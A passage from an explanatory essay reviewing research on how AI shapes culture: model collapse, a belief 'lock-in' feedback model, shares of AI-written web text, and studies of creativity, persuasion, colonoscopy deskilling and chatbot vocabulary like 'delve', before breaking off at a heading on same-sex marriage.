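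## Machine-learning studies: training AI on culture that AI has shaped

An AI system can preserve a craft only if the models that replace it retain the relevant knowledge. Developers replace their models every few months and train the new ones largely on text and images from the web, which now include a great deal of earlier models' output. Machine-learning researchers who study what is lost in this process worry mainly about model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models are repeatedly trained on earlier models' output.

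### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest case needs no neural network. Suppose the tempos of a region's folk songs follow a bell curve with an average of 100 beats per minute and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. A program measures the tempos of 100 songs, fits a bell curve to them and composes 100 new songs with tempos drawn from that curve. The next program does the same using only the new songs, and so on.

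Each program measures the spread around the average of its own sample, which sits slightly closer to those songs than the true average does, so it underestimates the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1% on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 12 beats. At the start, about one song in 44 was faster than 140 beats. If the average tempo stayed at 100, only about one in 2,100 would be that fast by then. But the average also drifts at random, typically by about 16 beats over the same period, so fast songs might vanish while slow ones became normal, or the reverse.

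The 37% is an average over many hypothetical runs, and a few runs that keep unusually high variance pull it up. A typical run keeps only about 13% of the variance, and it is the better guide here because a culture has only one history. The standard statistical correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, removes the average loss completely, but the typical run still falls to about 36%.

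Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero. They distinguished early collapse, in which rare things disappear, from late collapse, in which the output barely resembles the original. They also trained a small language model on real text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

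That paper made model collapse famous, but it is now mostly of historical interest. The model was tiny by current standards, and in the harsher version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded all the original text after the first generation. When they kept a random 10% of it, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

Training a model on web text doesn't remove that text from the web, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, later models got worse. When the researchers added the new stories to the earlier ones, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether later models continue to match their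 starting data, regardless of its source.

A simplified mathematical model shows why keeping the old data helps. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same squared error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times the total after one. If the data accumulate, the second generation's output is only half of the data, the third's is a third, and so on. The squared error added by the second, third and fourth generations therefore shrinks to 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of the first generation's. The total stays below 1.65 times the first generation's squared error, no matter how many generations follow.

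Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that if the programs keep all the folk songs, including the 100 real ones, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original.

The results were less reassuring when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of models on photographs of faces. Error kept rising slowly even with accumulating data. The later models still produced both men and women, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. This pattern is more worrying for culture because a model can perform well on average while losing minor variations.

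Turgeman and Tirer also studied a pile that receives a mixture of human and AI data in every round, with no labels to tell them apart. Any fixed share of human data, however small, eventually brings the estimate back to the truth. The speed depends heavily on whether AI supplies more than half of the new data:

| AI's share of new data | How much larger the pile must grow to halve the squared error |
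|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About a quadrillion times |

By one estimate, AI already writes about half of new web articles, so this threshold may be close. But the numbers describe the average of a bell curve and aren't a forecast for language models. Turgeman and Tirer's own test with an image generator mostly followed the theory, except that the model eventually stopped improving when the AI share was high.

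### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Some results sound much more alarming. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a proof that a model can stop improving as its training data grow, even if only 0.1% of the data are AI-made. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the human share approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

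Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then leveled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any worsening. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. Likewise, a model that stops improving because 0.1% of its training data is AI-generated is not necessarily getting worse.

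Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect catastrophic failure. Taking a simple model of total collapse at face value, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing it. They do expect models to lose rare material, but they don't know how much or how fast. If a local belief appears in one of every 1,000 texts, and the next model learns from 1,000 texts that the current one has generated, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the belief. In that case, no later model in the series can recover it. A developer could restore it from older human text, which the leading companies already hold, but only if somebody noticed it was missing.

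Models have kept improving rapidly even as AI text has spread across the web, so technical collapse seems unlikely to make cultural change irreversible. The research is incomplete, however, because it treats human culture as fixed. In the folk-song example, a programmer can always record more real songs. But if the region's singers now learn their songs from the program, the new recordings will have drifted too, and separating human data from AI data will no longer solve the problem.

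### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study this larger loop, in which AI models learn from people who have learned from AI. They argue that it could entrench false beliefs, and begin with a mathematical model of trust.

The model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate a quantity, such as the depth of a lake. Each person keeps taking slightly inaccurate measurements. At every step, the AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, and each person then combines the announcement with their own measurements. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's stated certainty, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other side as much as one's own evidence, and 0 means ignoring the other side.

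People who consult the AI count some of their own evidence twice. Suppose Mara has measured the lake ten times and reported her estimate. The AI's answer rests partly on her measurements, but she treats it as an independent opinion and becomes more confident. Like everyone else, she then reports her new confidence, the AI incorporates it, and its next answer passes it back to her.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much certainty returns on each trip around the loop. If each person becomes one unit more certain, the AI adds up N − 1 reports and gains (N − 1)λ₁ units. Each person then takes in a share λ₂ of that. One unit has come back as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units, although nobody has measured anything. The critical value is therefore **(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1**. With 101 agents, the two sides reach it when each gives the other a weight of only 0.1:

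| Both weights | After one loop | After two loops | After three loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

In the first row, the echoes die out and the group eventually finds the true depth. In the second row, the group also finds it but becomes overconfident along the way. In the last row, false certainty grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so new measurements soon carry almost no weight and the estimate freezes at a wrong value.

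"Wrong" here means only "not exactly right." Because the frozen estimate averages what 100 people found early on, it would typically be off by roughly a tenth of one person's usual measuring error, if the errors were independent and the two weights equal. More seriously, the group can no longer learn. If everyone had started with the same badly marked measuring line, later accurate measurements would not correct the estimate.

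The formula also seems to make lock-in almost certain in a large population, where N could be a billion, but this depends on the AI becoming more certain with every additional user. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows. If an AI averaged its users, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), then N would cancel out and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1. People would then have to trust the AI's certainty more than their own evidence, which is plausible for tax law but much less so for whether their marriage is happy.

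### If users learn to discount the AI

People in the model could escape lock-in if they distrusted the AI enough. Qiu and colleagues extend their proof to changing levels of trust, but only if trust changes slowly and the product of the two weights, summed over everyone, stays above 1 throughout. In the group of 101 with both weights at 0.2, people could break the loop by cutting their trust in the AI below 0.05. If they ignored it completely, they would recover at once, because everyone keeps a private average of their own measurements that the AI doesn't affect.

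Real people have no such private record. Someone who has discussed politics with a chatbot for ten years cannot easily tell which opinions they would otherwise hold. Distrust among only some people might not be enough either. If half of the 100 people stopped listening, the figure for the group would fall only from 4 to 2, and the other half would stay locked in. The skeptics would have sound estimates but could not share them, because people in the model never talk to one another.

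In reality people do talk, check facts and learn from events. AI systems also learn from sources other than their users' opinions, such as experiments and mathematical proofs. Qiu and colleagues leave open how these influences compare with the feedback loop. Outside correction would presumably be weaker for questions of value, which no measurement can settle.

### Simulated debaters and real conversations

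To see how the loop might work with opinions in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions drawn from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including population decline and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In each round they consulted an "authority," another copy of the model that could see the group's opinions and supposedly had expertise. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on Ginsburg began on both sides and clustered at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

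The extreme views may come from the instructions, which told the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The loss of variety is harder to dismiss but less surprising, since all the agents consulted the same source and none received new evidence.

Real conversations provide a better test. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts from these conversations, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They concentrated on value-laden topics, meaning morality, politics and religion.

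On those topics, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Across all topics, it fell with both. The researchers also checked whether diversity turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model, since new versions had learned from more recent human data. By their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. For the last GPT-3.5 update, though, four of the five other measures showed no statistically significant fall.

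They then followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for differences in time, language and conversation length. All six measures indicated lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The agreement in direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six measures describe largely the same conversations.

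A downturn after an update could also have other causes. The new version might be better at some tasks or refuse others, leading people to use it for different work. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an uncertain guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and propose randomized trials, for example with a browser extension that changes the answers some users see. Experiments on individual users can show that AI changes opinions. To establish the loop, researchers would also have to show that retrained models learn the changed opinions and pass them on.

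### How much AI text is in the mix

Both model collapse and the feedback loop depend on how much of the available text AI has shaped. The one-in-four estimate described earlier, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, is based on a sample of 5.1 million web pages. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

The stated error range is narrow, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but it is valid only if the researchers corrected properly for their detectors' mistakes. Language models wrote very little of the web in 2019, yet the corrected estimates for that year range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the sites were. An error of a few points in today's figure would therefore not be surprising. Detection is also harder outside English, where one of the two detectors caught only 15% of AI text in tests, so the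 researchers relied on the other. The figure also includes AI-edited pages, so a human essay polished by a chatbot may count as much as a page of spam.

The average conceals large differences between places. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) collects earlier estimates for particular platforms, and the table combines some of them with the newer figures:

| What researchers counted | Period | Share with AI text |
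|---|---|---|
| Pages on the least connected sites | August 2026 | 28% |
| Pages on the best connected sites | August 2026 | 12% |
| Articles in American newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9% |
| New articles in English Wikipedia | Before late 2025 | Over 5% |
| Posts on Reddit | January 2022 to July 2024 | 2.5% |

The older figures are probably too low now. But most of the recent growth comes from small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, so developers can get cleaner text by favoring well-connected sites and older pages.

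Imperfect detectors would help too. Suppose AI wrote half of 1,000 new pages, and a detector catches 80% of the AI pages but wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. Filtering leaves 490 human pages and 100 AI pages, which cuts AI's share from 50% to 17%. By Turgeman and Tirer's reckoning, that would move a developer well away from the threshold at which learning slows. But the human pages lost would mostly be the ones that read like AI, so if people pick up a chatbot's style, a filter could hide that change from anyone who studies the filtered text.

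### Two uses of a human baseline

Developers want a human baseline (a record made before AI's influence, or kept apart from it) as clean training text, and old text keeps most of its value for that purpose. It is harder for researchers to use a baseline as a reference point for how people have changed.

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, point out that social scientists now use language models to map a culture's ideas while the same models help write what that culture produces. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that as the models describe a culture's current state more precisely, they become worse at predicting how it will change. The comparison is loose, since no law of nature sets the limit, and researchers could avoid some of the problem by using a model not trained on AI-influenced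 text.

To allow for changes that would have happened without AI, researchers also need more than one earlier snapshot. If 20% of school essays ended with a moral in 2012, 30% in 2022 and 45% in 2032, researchers who compared 2032 only with 2022 might attribute the whole 15-point rise to AI, though the earlier trend suggests that 10 of those points would have come anyway. Estimating such a trend requires text from many years, so it depends on archives keeping copies with reliable dates.

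### Models that stop at a chosen year

Some researchers have trained language models only on text from before a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose training text ends at 1840. Asking a current chatbot to imitate an earlier period is no substitute, because neither instructions nor extra training removes its anachronisms, according to work cited in *Lüshi-1840*.

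Keeping later material out of historical training text is difficult. One model trained on nineteenth-century London text sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google." Another, Talkie-1930, correctly identified who was US president in 1936. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps and web addresses from their training text, then measured the probability their model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913, while a modern model's probabilities hardly changed with the date.

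Even TypewriterLM is not entirely free of modern AI. When the researchers taught it to answer questions, Anthropic's Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then reviewed. The answers came from old documents, and the researchers allowed almost no words that the documents did not contain. The model is also much weaker than modern ones, scoring 43% on a set of easy school science questions where a smaller model from 2025 scored 77%. Nearly 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library, so it is a baseline for what educated people published and offers little evidence of what farmhands believed or sang.

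A cut-off of 1913 is too early for measuring AI's influence, because a century of other changes separates it from today. Models whose training data stops just before ChatGPT's release would be more useful. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists several model families with yearly cut-offs, including one from 1999 to 2024 and another from 2011 to 2022. Their makers built them to test financial and other forecasts fairly, but researchers could also use them to estimate how people would have written about later events. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a model that was trained on text from one period and successfully forecast the arguments American partisans made in later crises. The gap between such a forecast and what people actually wrote would reflect AI's influence along with the effects of wars, elections and everything else the model could not predict. To isolate AI's influence, researchers would also need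 to study people who had lived through the same events with little exposure to AI.

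## Studies of AI users: whether effects fade when people stop or take notice

Researchers can run small experiments with a comparison group, which isn't available in historical text. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI for a while, take the AI away, and test both groups again later. Random assignment means that the groups differ at the start only by chance. Taking the AI away matters because a test taken with it would measure the AI's contribution along with the person's. The later test shows whether any remaining difference between the groups is shrinking.

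The important result is the difference between the groups. People who write with a chatbot for a month may write better at the end just from practice, but the comparison group has had the same practice.

### Ideas after ChatGPT

The best-known experiment of this kind is nicknamed "creative scar," after its 2025 version. In an earlier version, *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recruited 61 university students. Each day for a week, the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and proposed new features for a product. Everyone worked unaided on the first and last days. In between, 31 had ChatGPT and 30 did not. A month later, everyone listed uses for a sponge, again without help.

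Raters who did not know which group an answer came from scored the ideas for novelty. Software measured how close the answers within each group were in meaning, with 1 for identical. These are the results for the object task:

| Day | Who had ChatGPT | Novelty (comparison group / ChatGPT group) | Similarity (comparison group / ChatGPT group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 7.5 / 8.8 | 0.36 / 0.35 |
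| 6 | ChatGPT group | 14.8 / 39.8 | 0.38 / 0.53 |
| 7 | Nobody | 13.0 / 17.6 | 0.33 / 0.36 |
| 30 | Nobody | 2.4 / 2.6 | 0.33 / 0.39 |

Scores depend heavily on the object, so only comparisons within a row are informative. Most of the gain in novelty vanished as soon as the students lost access to ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues report no significant difference at 30 days, although one of their tables shows a significant advantage for the ChatGPT group. Either way, the students who had used ChatGPT did no worse than those who hadn't, so "scar" is too strong a word for the effect on creativity.

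The effect on similarity lasted better. The similarity gap averaged 0.13 over the five days with ChatGPT, fell to 0.03 the next day (day 7), and was 0.06 a month later, a little under half the five-day average. The apparent growth after day 7 may come from the study's design. On day 7 the students repeated the tasks from day 1, so some of them probably remembered ideas they had before they were given ChatGPT, whereas the sponge task a month later was new to them.

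The 30-day result comes from one task and 61 people. Each student's answers are compared with everyone else's, so a few students with very ordinary ideas can noticeably raise a group's average similarity. The finding should be replicated with many more people before anyone builds on it.

Other experiments give it some support. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and found that people who use AI produce somewhat more similar work. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, according to *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a conference paper on the same analysis. In a few of the studies, people then did new tasks, and some of the similarity carried over. De Rooij and Biskjaer called this evidence preliminary in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative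 output more uniform*.

### Opinions after a persuasive chatbot

Chatbots can also change opinions, but much of the change had faded in follow-ups. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used chatbots to try to persuade British adults of a particular position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

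A single follow-up cannot show where the fading ends. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points, and 4 points remain after a month. At least three different futures fit that result:

| How the shift fades | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 4 | 1.6 | Almost 0 |
| More and more slowly | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Quickly, then not at all | 4 | 4 | 4 |

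A second test at two months would go a long way toward telling these apart.

People who use chatbots regularly also don't go a month without using them. If the shift fades at the constant rate but the person has a similar conversation every month, the effect builds up until it swings between about 7 points just before each conversation and 17 just after. Regular use makes the effect larger in this example, but it would still fade at the same rate once the conversations stopped.

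AI can also persuade people without making an argument. *AI与人* ("AI and People"), a Chinese newspaper report by Liu Xia (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers secretly set an autocomplete tool to suggest text favorable or unfavorable to social media. The suggestions affected what people wrote, and surveys several weeks later still found an effect on their opinions. Opinions on the death penalty were affected too.

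### Medical skill after a period with AI

Colonoscopies are a good test of lost skill because doctors record what they find. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps, and AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced such software in routine practice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The figures cover 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors.

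The doctors were still using AI with other patients, so the study did not test what happens when people stop using it. It was also not randomized, so seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, did test withdrawal. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up, 5,013 in all. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

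| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The last phase did not differ significantly from the first in either group. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement mostly because the mix of doctors changed. Three of the seven, who had found fewer polyps than the group's average from the start, performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. After allowing for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as before AI.

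For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding polyps after using AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in the Polish study. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but not against a loss half that size. The two studies also counted different kinds of polyp, which limits the comparison.

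Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss might disappear once they stopped using AI, which is plausible, but nobody has observed it. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it or had anything to recover. The less experienced doctors had, on average, about 17 months of ordinary practice between the first phase and the last, and learning over that time could have hidden a loss. A comparison group that never used the software would have helped with both problems.

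All these doctors had also learned to find polyps before they got the software. Someone who trains with AI from the beginning has no earlier skill to fall back on. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. This is encouraging, but the study compared only six doctors.

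### The rise and fall of "delve"

Researchers can track word use to watch an AI-influenced trait spread through a population and then retreat. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, most notoriously "delve", far more than people did. The use of "delve" in scientific writing rose soon after ChatGPT's release, but people may only have been pasting in the chatbot's text. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have picked up a word themselves.

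Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a paper they updated in 2026, analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes that their software had classified as unscripted. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release. The table gives the difference between the real figure and this estimate:

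| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| A sample across all topics | +9% | −35% |

Other words have stayed. "Boast," "meticulous" and "showcase" were still more common than expected at the end of the period.

To test whether talking to a chatbot can change people's vocabulary, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup." Participants spent the next three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles, then described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The researchers call this entrenchment, which is a strong claim given that they tested the habit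 only three minutes after the game.

In scientific papers, the decline began earlier. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, studied the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve," "intricate," "realm" and several similar words became less common from April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Some other researchers attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta reply that GPT-4o came out in May, too late to have started it. They think scientists were avoiding words that had gained a bad reputation.

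The pattern is also unusual for scientific writing. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) looked for style words that became common and then fell back, and found substantially more between 2022 and 2025 than in any of the eight earlier three-year periods it examined. Words connected with research topics changed much less, so ordinary shifts in what scientists study do not explain the pattern.

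### Reversal or concealment

In Geng and Trotta's data, "significant" and "additionally" kept rising after "delve" began to fall, while "is" and "are," which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept declining. If scientists had gone back to writing without AI, all the words that chatbots favor should have declined together. Few readers would suspect an abstract because it contained "significant," so authors had little reason to remove it.

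Later studies show the same split:

- *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 terms associated with chatbots, and more than a third became less common in 2025. "Delve" fell from 4.9% of articles to 2.1%, which is still about four times its level before ChatGPT. "Nuanced" rose from 6.7% to 8.2%.
- *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) lists "delve," "realm" and "intricate" among the words that rose and then dropped. "Emphasize" and "underscore" are among those that surged and stayed, while plain words such as "good," "show" and "happen" declined.
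- *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer models favor "via" and "beyond" in titles, and that both words have been unusually common in real titles since 2025.

The evidence from papers points mostly to authors hiding their use of AI, along with changes in the models themselves. An author can delete "delve" or tell the chatbot not to use it. Geng and Trotta told a model to avoid four notorious words while revising abstracts. It used them less but didn't drop them entirely, and the abstracts were still AI-revised.

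Unlike writers, people on a podcast can't edit their words as they talk, so if they have stopped saying "delve," that habit has reversed, whatever their motive. But its use fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, which means some people who would have said it anyway now avoid it. AI is still influencing their vocabulary, in the opposite direction. Newer models may also have contributed to the fall, since GPT-5 favors "delve" much less than its predecessors did. And the estimate of how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT becomes less reliable as more time passes since its release. For the sample across all topics, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 7% to 57%.

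Taking notice therefore works best on traits that people can recognize and find embarrassing. It does much less to counter a gradual rise in the use of "significant," and there is no reason to expect it to work better on a shared way of structuring an argument, which is harder to spot than a word.

### How little time the studies cover

Controlled studies have followed people for only a short time, usually after very brief use of AI:

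| Study | Time with AI | Last test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 5 days | A month later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 9 minutes | A month later |
| Yakura and colleagues (experiment) | One game of 12 rounds | 3 minutes later |
| Pedersen and colleagues | About 100 or more colonoscopies for most doctors | About 4 to 6 months later, on average |

AI's boost to creative work fades almost as soon as people stop using it. Its persuasive effect fades by more than half in a month, and chatbot words that become notorious can fall out of use within a year or two. The best candidates for lasting effects are sameness of ideas and the less conspicuous chatbot words, but the evidence on ideas is thin, and the words have persisted while people kept using AI. No study described here shows whether doctors who have lost skill regain it. None covers people who stopped using AI after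 relying on it for years, which is the case that matters most for a claim about permanent change.

### Why people could recover when a culture does not

Participants in a withdrawal study return to a society that the experiment has not changed. For a month after arguing with Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot, people talked to friends and followed news that the conversation had not affected, which may be part of the reason the effect faded.

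Suppose AI use has moved people's writing 10 points toward a chatbot's style. The AI then disappears, and each month everyone's writing moves halfway toward the average style in their town.

| Who had used AI | Average style in the town | A former user after six months | A non-user after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in a large town | About 0 | 0.2 | About 0 |
| Half the town | 5 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
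| Everyone | 10 | 10 | There are none |

The single user recovers almost completely, but nobody does if everyone has used AI. In the middle row, half of the effect has spread after six months to people who never used the AI. Former users and non-users then differ by only 0.2 points, which would mislead a researcher into thinking the effect had faded.

Real towns also contain old books and people who remember how they used to write, and both would pull the average back. The decline of "delve" shows that a profession can quickly drop a habit once it becomes embarrassing, even while its members keep using AI. Liu Xia reports a broader version of this argument, that culture resists becoming too uniform because people want to be distinctive, especially when others might mistake their words for a machine's.

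The range of writing that people can draw on to develop a distinctive style may be narrowing, though. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, link the spread of AI writing tools to a decline in linguistic diversity across more than 880,000 texts. When they had language models polish people's writing, the variance in its complexity fell by 21% to 50%. If such a change became widespread, a person who then gave up AI would still read and learn from text that AI had made more uniform.

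Many people may also have no practical way to stop using AI. *Now Entering* (Horwath, 2026), an essay on AI in office work, describes a copywriter whose employer expects him to manage AI agents and not write at all. After a year of this, he told Horwath, "I don't know if I could do my job the old way." His firm's competitors use agents built on the same few models, so changing jobs might not help him.

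To study recovery in a culture, researchers would have to randomize communities instead of individuals. They could assign whole schools to use AI or do without it for several years, withdraw it from everyone in a school at once, and then follow those students and the classes that arrive later. If the new students picked up AI-influenced habits from their schoolmates, the effect would have continued after the AI was withdrawn. Even this design would not fully control students' exposure to AI, because most would have used it at home.

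## Survey data: what the replacement of one generation by the next does

As older people die and younger people with different upbringings take their place, a society's average view can change even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers call this cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in a particular year or span of years. It is a strong reason to doubt that any cultural change is permanent, because no generation fully controls what the next one will think. But it can also complete a change, once everyone who remembers what came before has died.

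### Sixty years of turnover

Suppose a country has equal numbers of adults of every age from 18 to 78, and 80% of each age group think people should write condolence letters without AI. From now on, only 20% of those turning 18 agree, and nobody ever changes their mind. Each year one-sixtieth of the adults die and 18-year-olds take their place, so support falls by (80 − 20)/60, or one percentage point a year. It reaches 50% after 30 years and levels off at 20% after 60.

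The last column of the table shows what happens if 80% of 18-year-olds hold the old view again from year 30 onward.

| Year | Adults who came of age before the change | Support if the young never return to the old view | Support if the young return to it from year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 90 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

In that column, national support stays at 50% for thirty years after the young have changed direction, because the people dying in those years hold the old view as often as the newcomers do. A pollster who reported the answers of 18-year-olds separately would see the revival at once, rather than a generation later in the national average.

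Generational turnover can also set off faster change. Suppose writing one's own letters is a convention that collapses once 30% of people reject it. Ten years of turnover would raise that share from 20% to 30%, and everyone else might then switch long before the older generations had died.

### Age, period and cohort

It is hard to tell from surveys whether a difference between young and old people will last. People may change as they grow older (an age effect), an event may change everyone's views at once (a period effect), or people born at different times may differ because of what they experienced when young (a cohort effect). *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey 2023) points out that researchers have only two variables for estimating these three effects. Once they know the survey year and a person's birth year, the person's age adds no new information.

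Suppose that surveys in 2000 and 2020 both find that 60% of 20-year-olds, 40% of 40-year-olds and 20% of 60-year-olds enjoy trying new technology. One possible explanation is that interest falls by a percentage point with each year of age. Another is that age makes no difference, but interest is a point higher with each later birth year, while growing disappointment with technology lowers everyone's interest by a point a year. Both explanations fit all six figures. But the first predicts no further change, while the second predicts that interest would rise by a point a year if the disappointment stopped growing in 2020.

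More surveys of the same kind would not separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth year. If a view changes by *a* points per year of age, *p* per calendar year and *c* per birth year, researchers can estimate *a* + *p* and *c* − *a* from surveys, but many combinations of the three numbers give the same two results. Researchers have to assume something about one of the effects or bring in other evidence. Interviewing the same people repeatedly shows whether individuals change, but it doesn't separate the effects of aging from those of events either.

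### How often adults change their minds

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used repeated interviews from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey followed several groups, interviewing each person three times over four years. If people's views change and stay changed, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their answers only waver around a settled view, the first two should predict the third equally well.

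One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If all 257 had been wavering, about 129 would have repeated the new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, which suggests that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the total, had changed their minds for good.

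About 40% of the 183 questions and scales showed no sign of lasting change, and on most of them less than 1% of people seemed to make a lasting change over two years. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change. Changes in social behavior, such as going to church, were more durable than changes in private attitudes, probably because other people help keep a habit going.

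These results support the idea that most change in attitudes comes from generational turnover, but small changes within people's lifetimes can add up. If a different 1% of people changed their minds every two years, 20% would have done so after forty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to longer-running surveys in which people's attitudes changed after major events in their lives. Kiley and Vaisey's method would also miss a shift that moved everyone equally in the same direction, because it measures how people change relative to each other. AI might cause such a shift if millions of people used the same few chatbots.

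### Same-sex marriage

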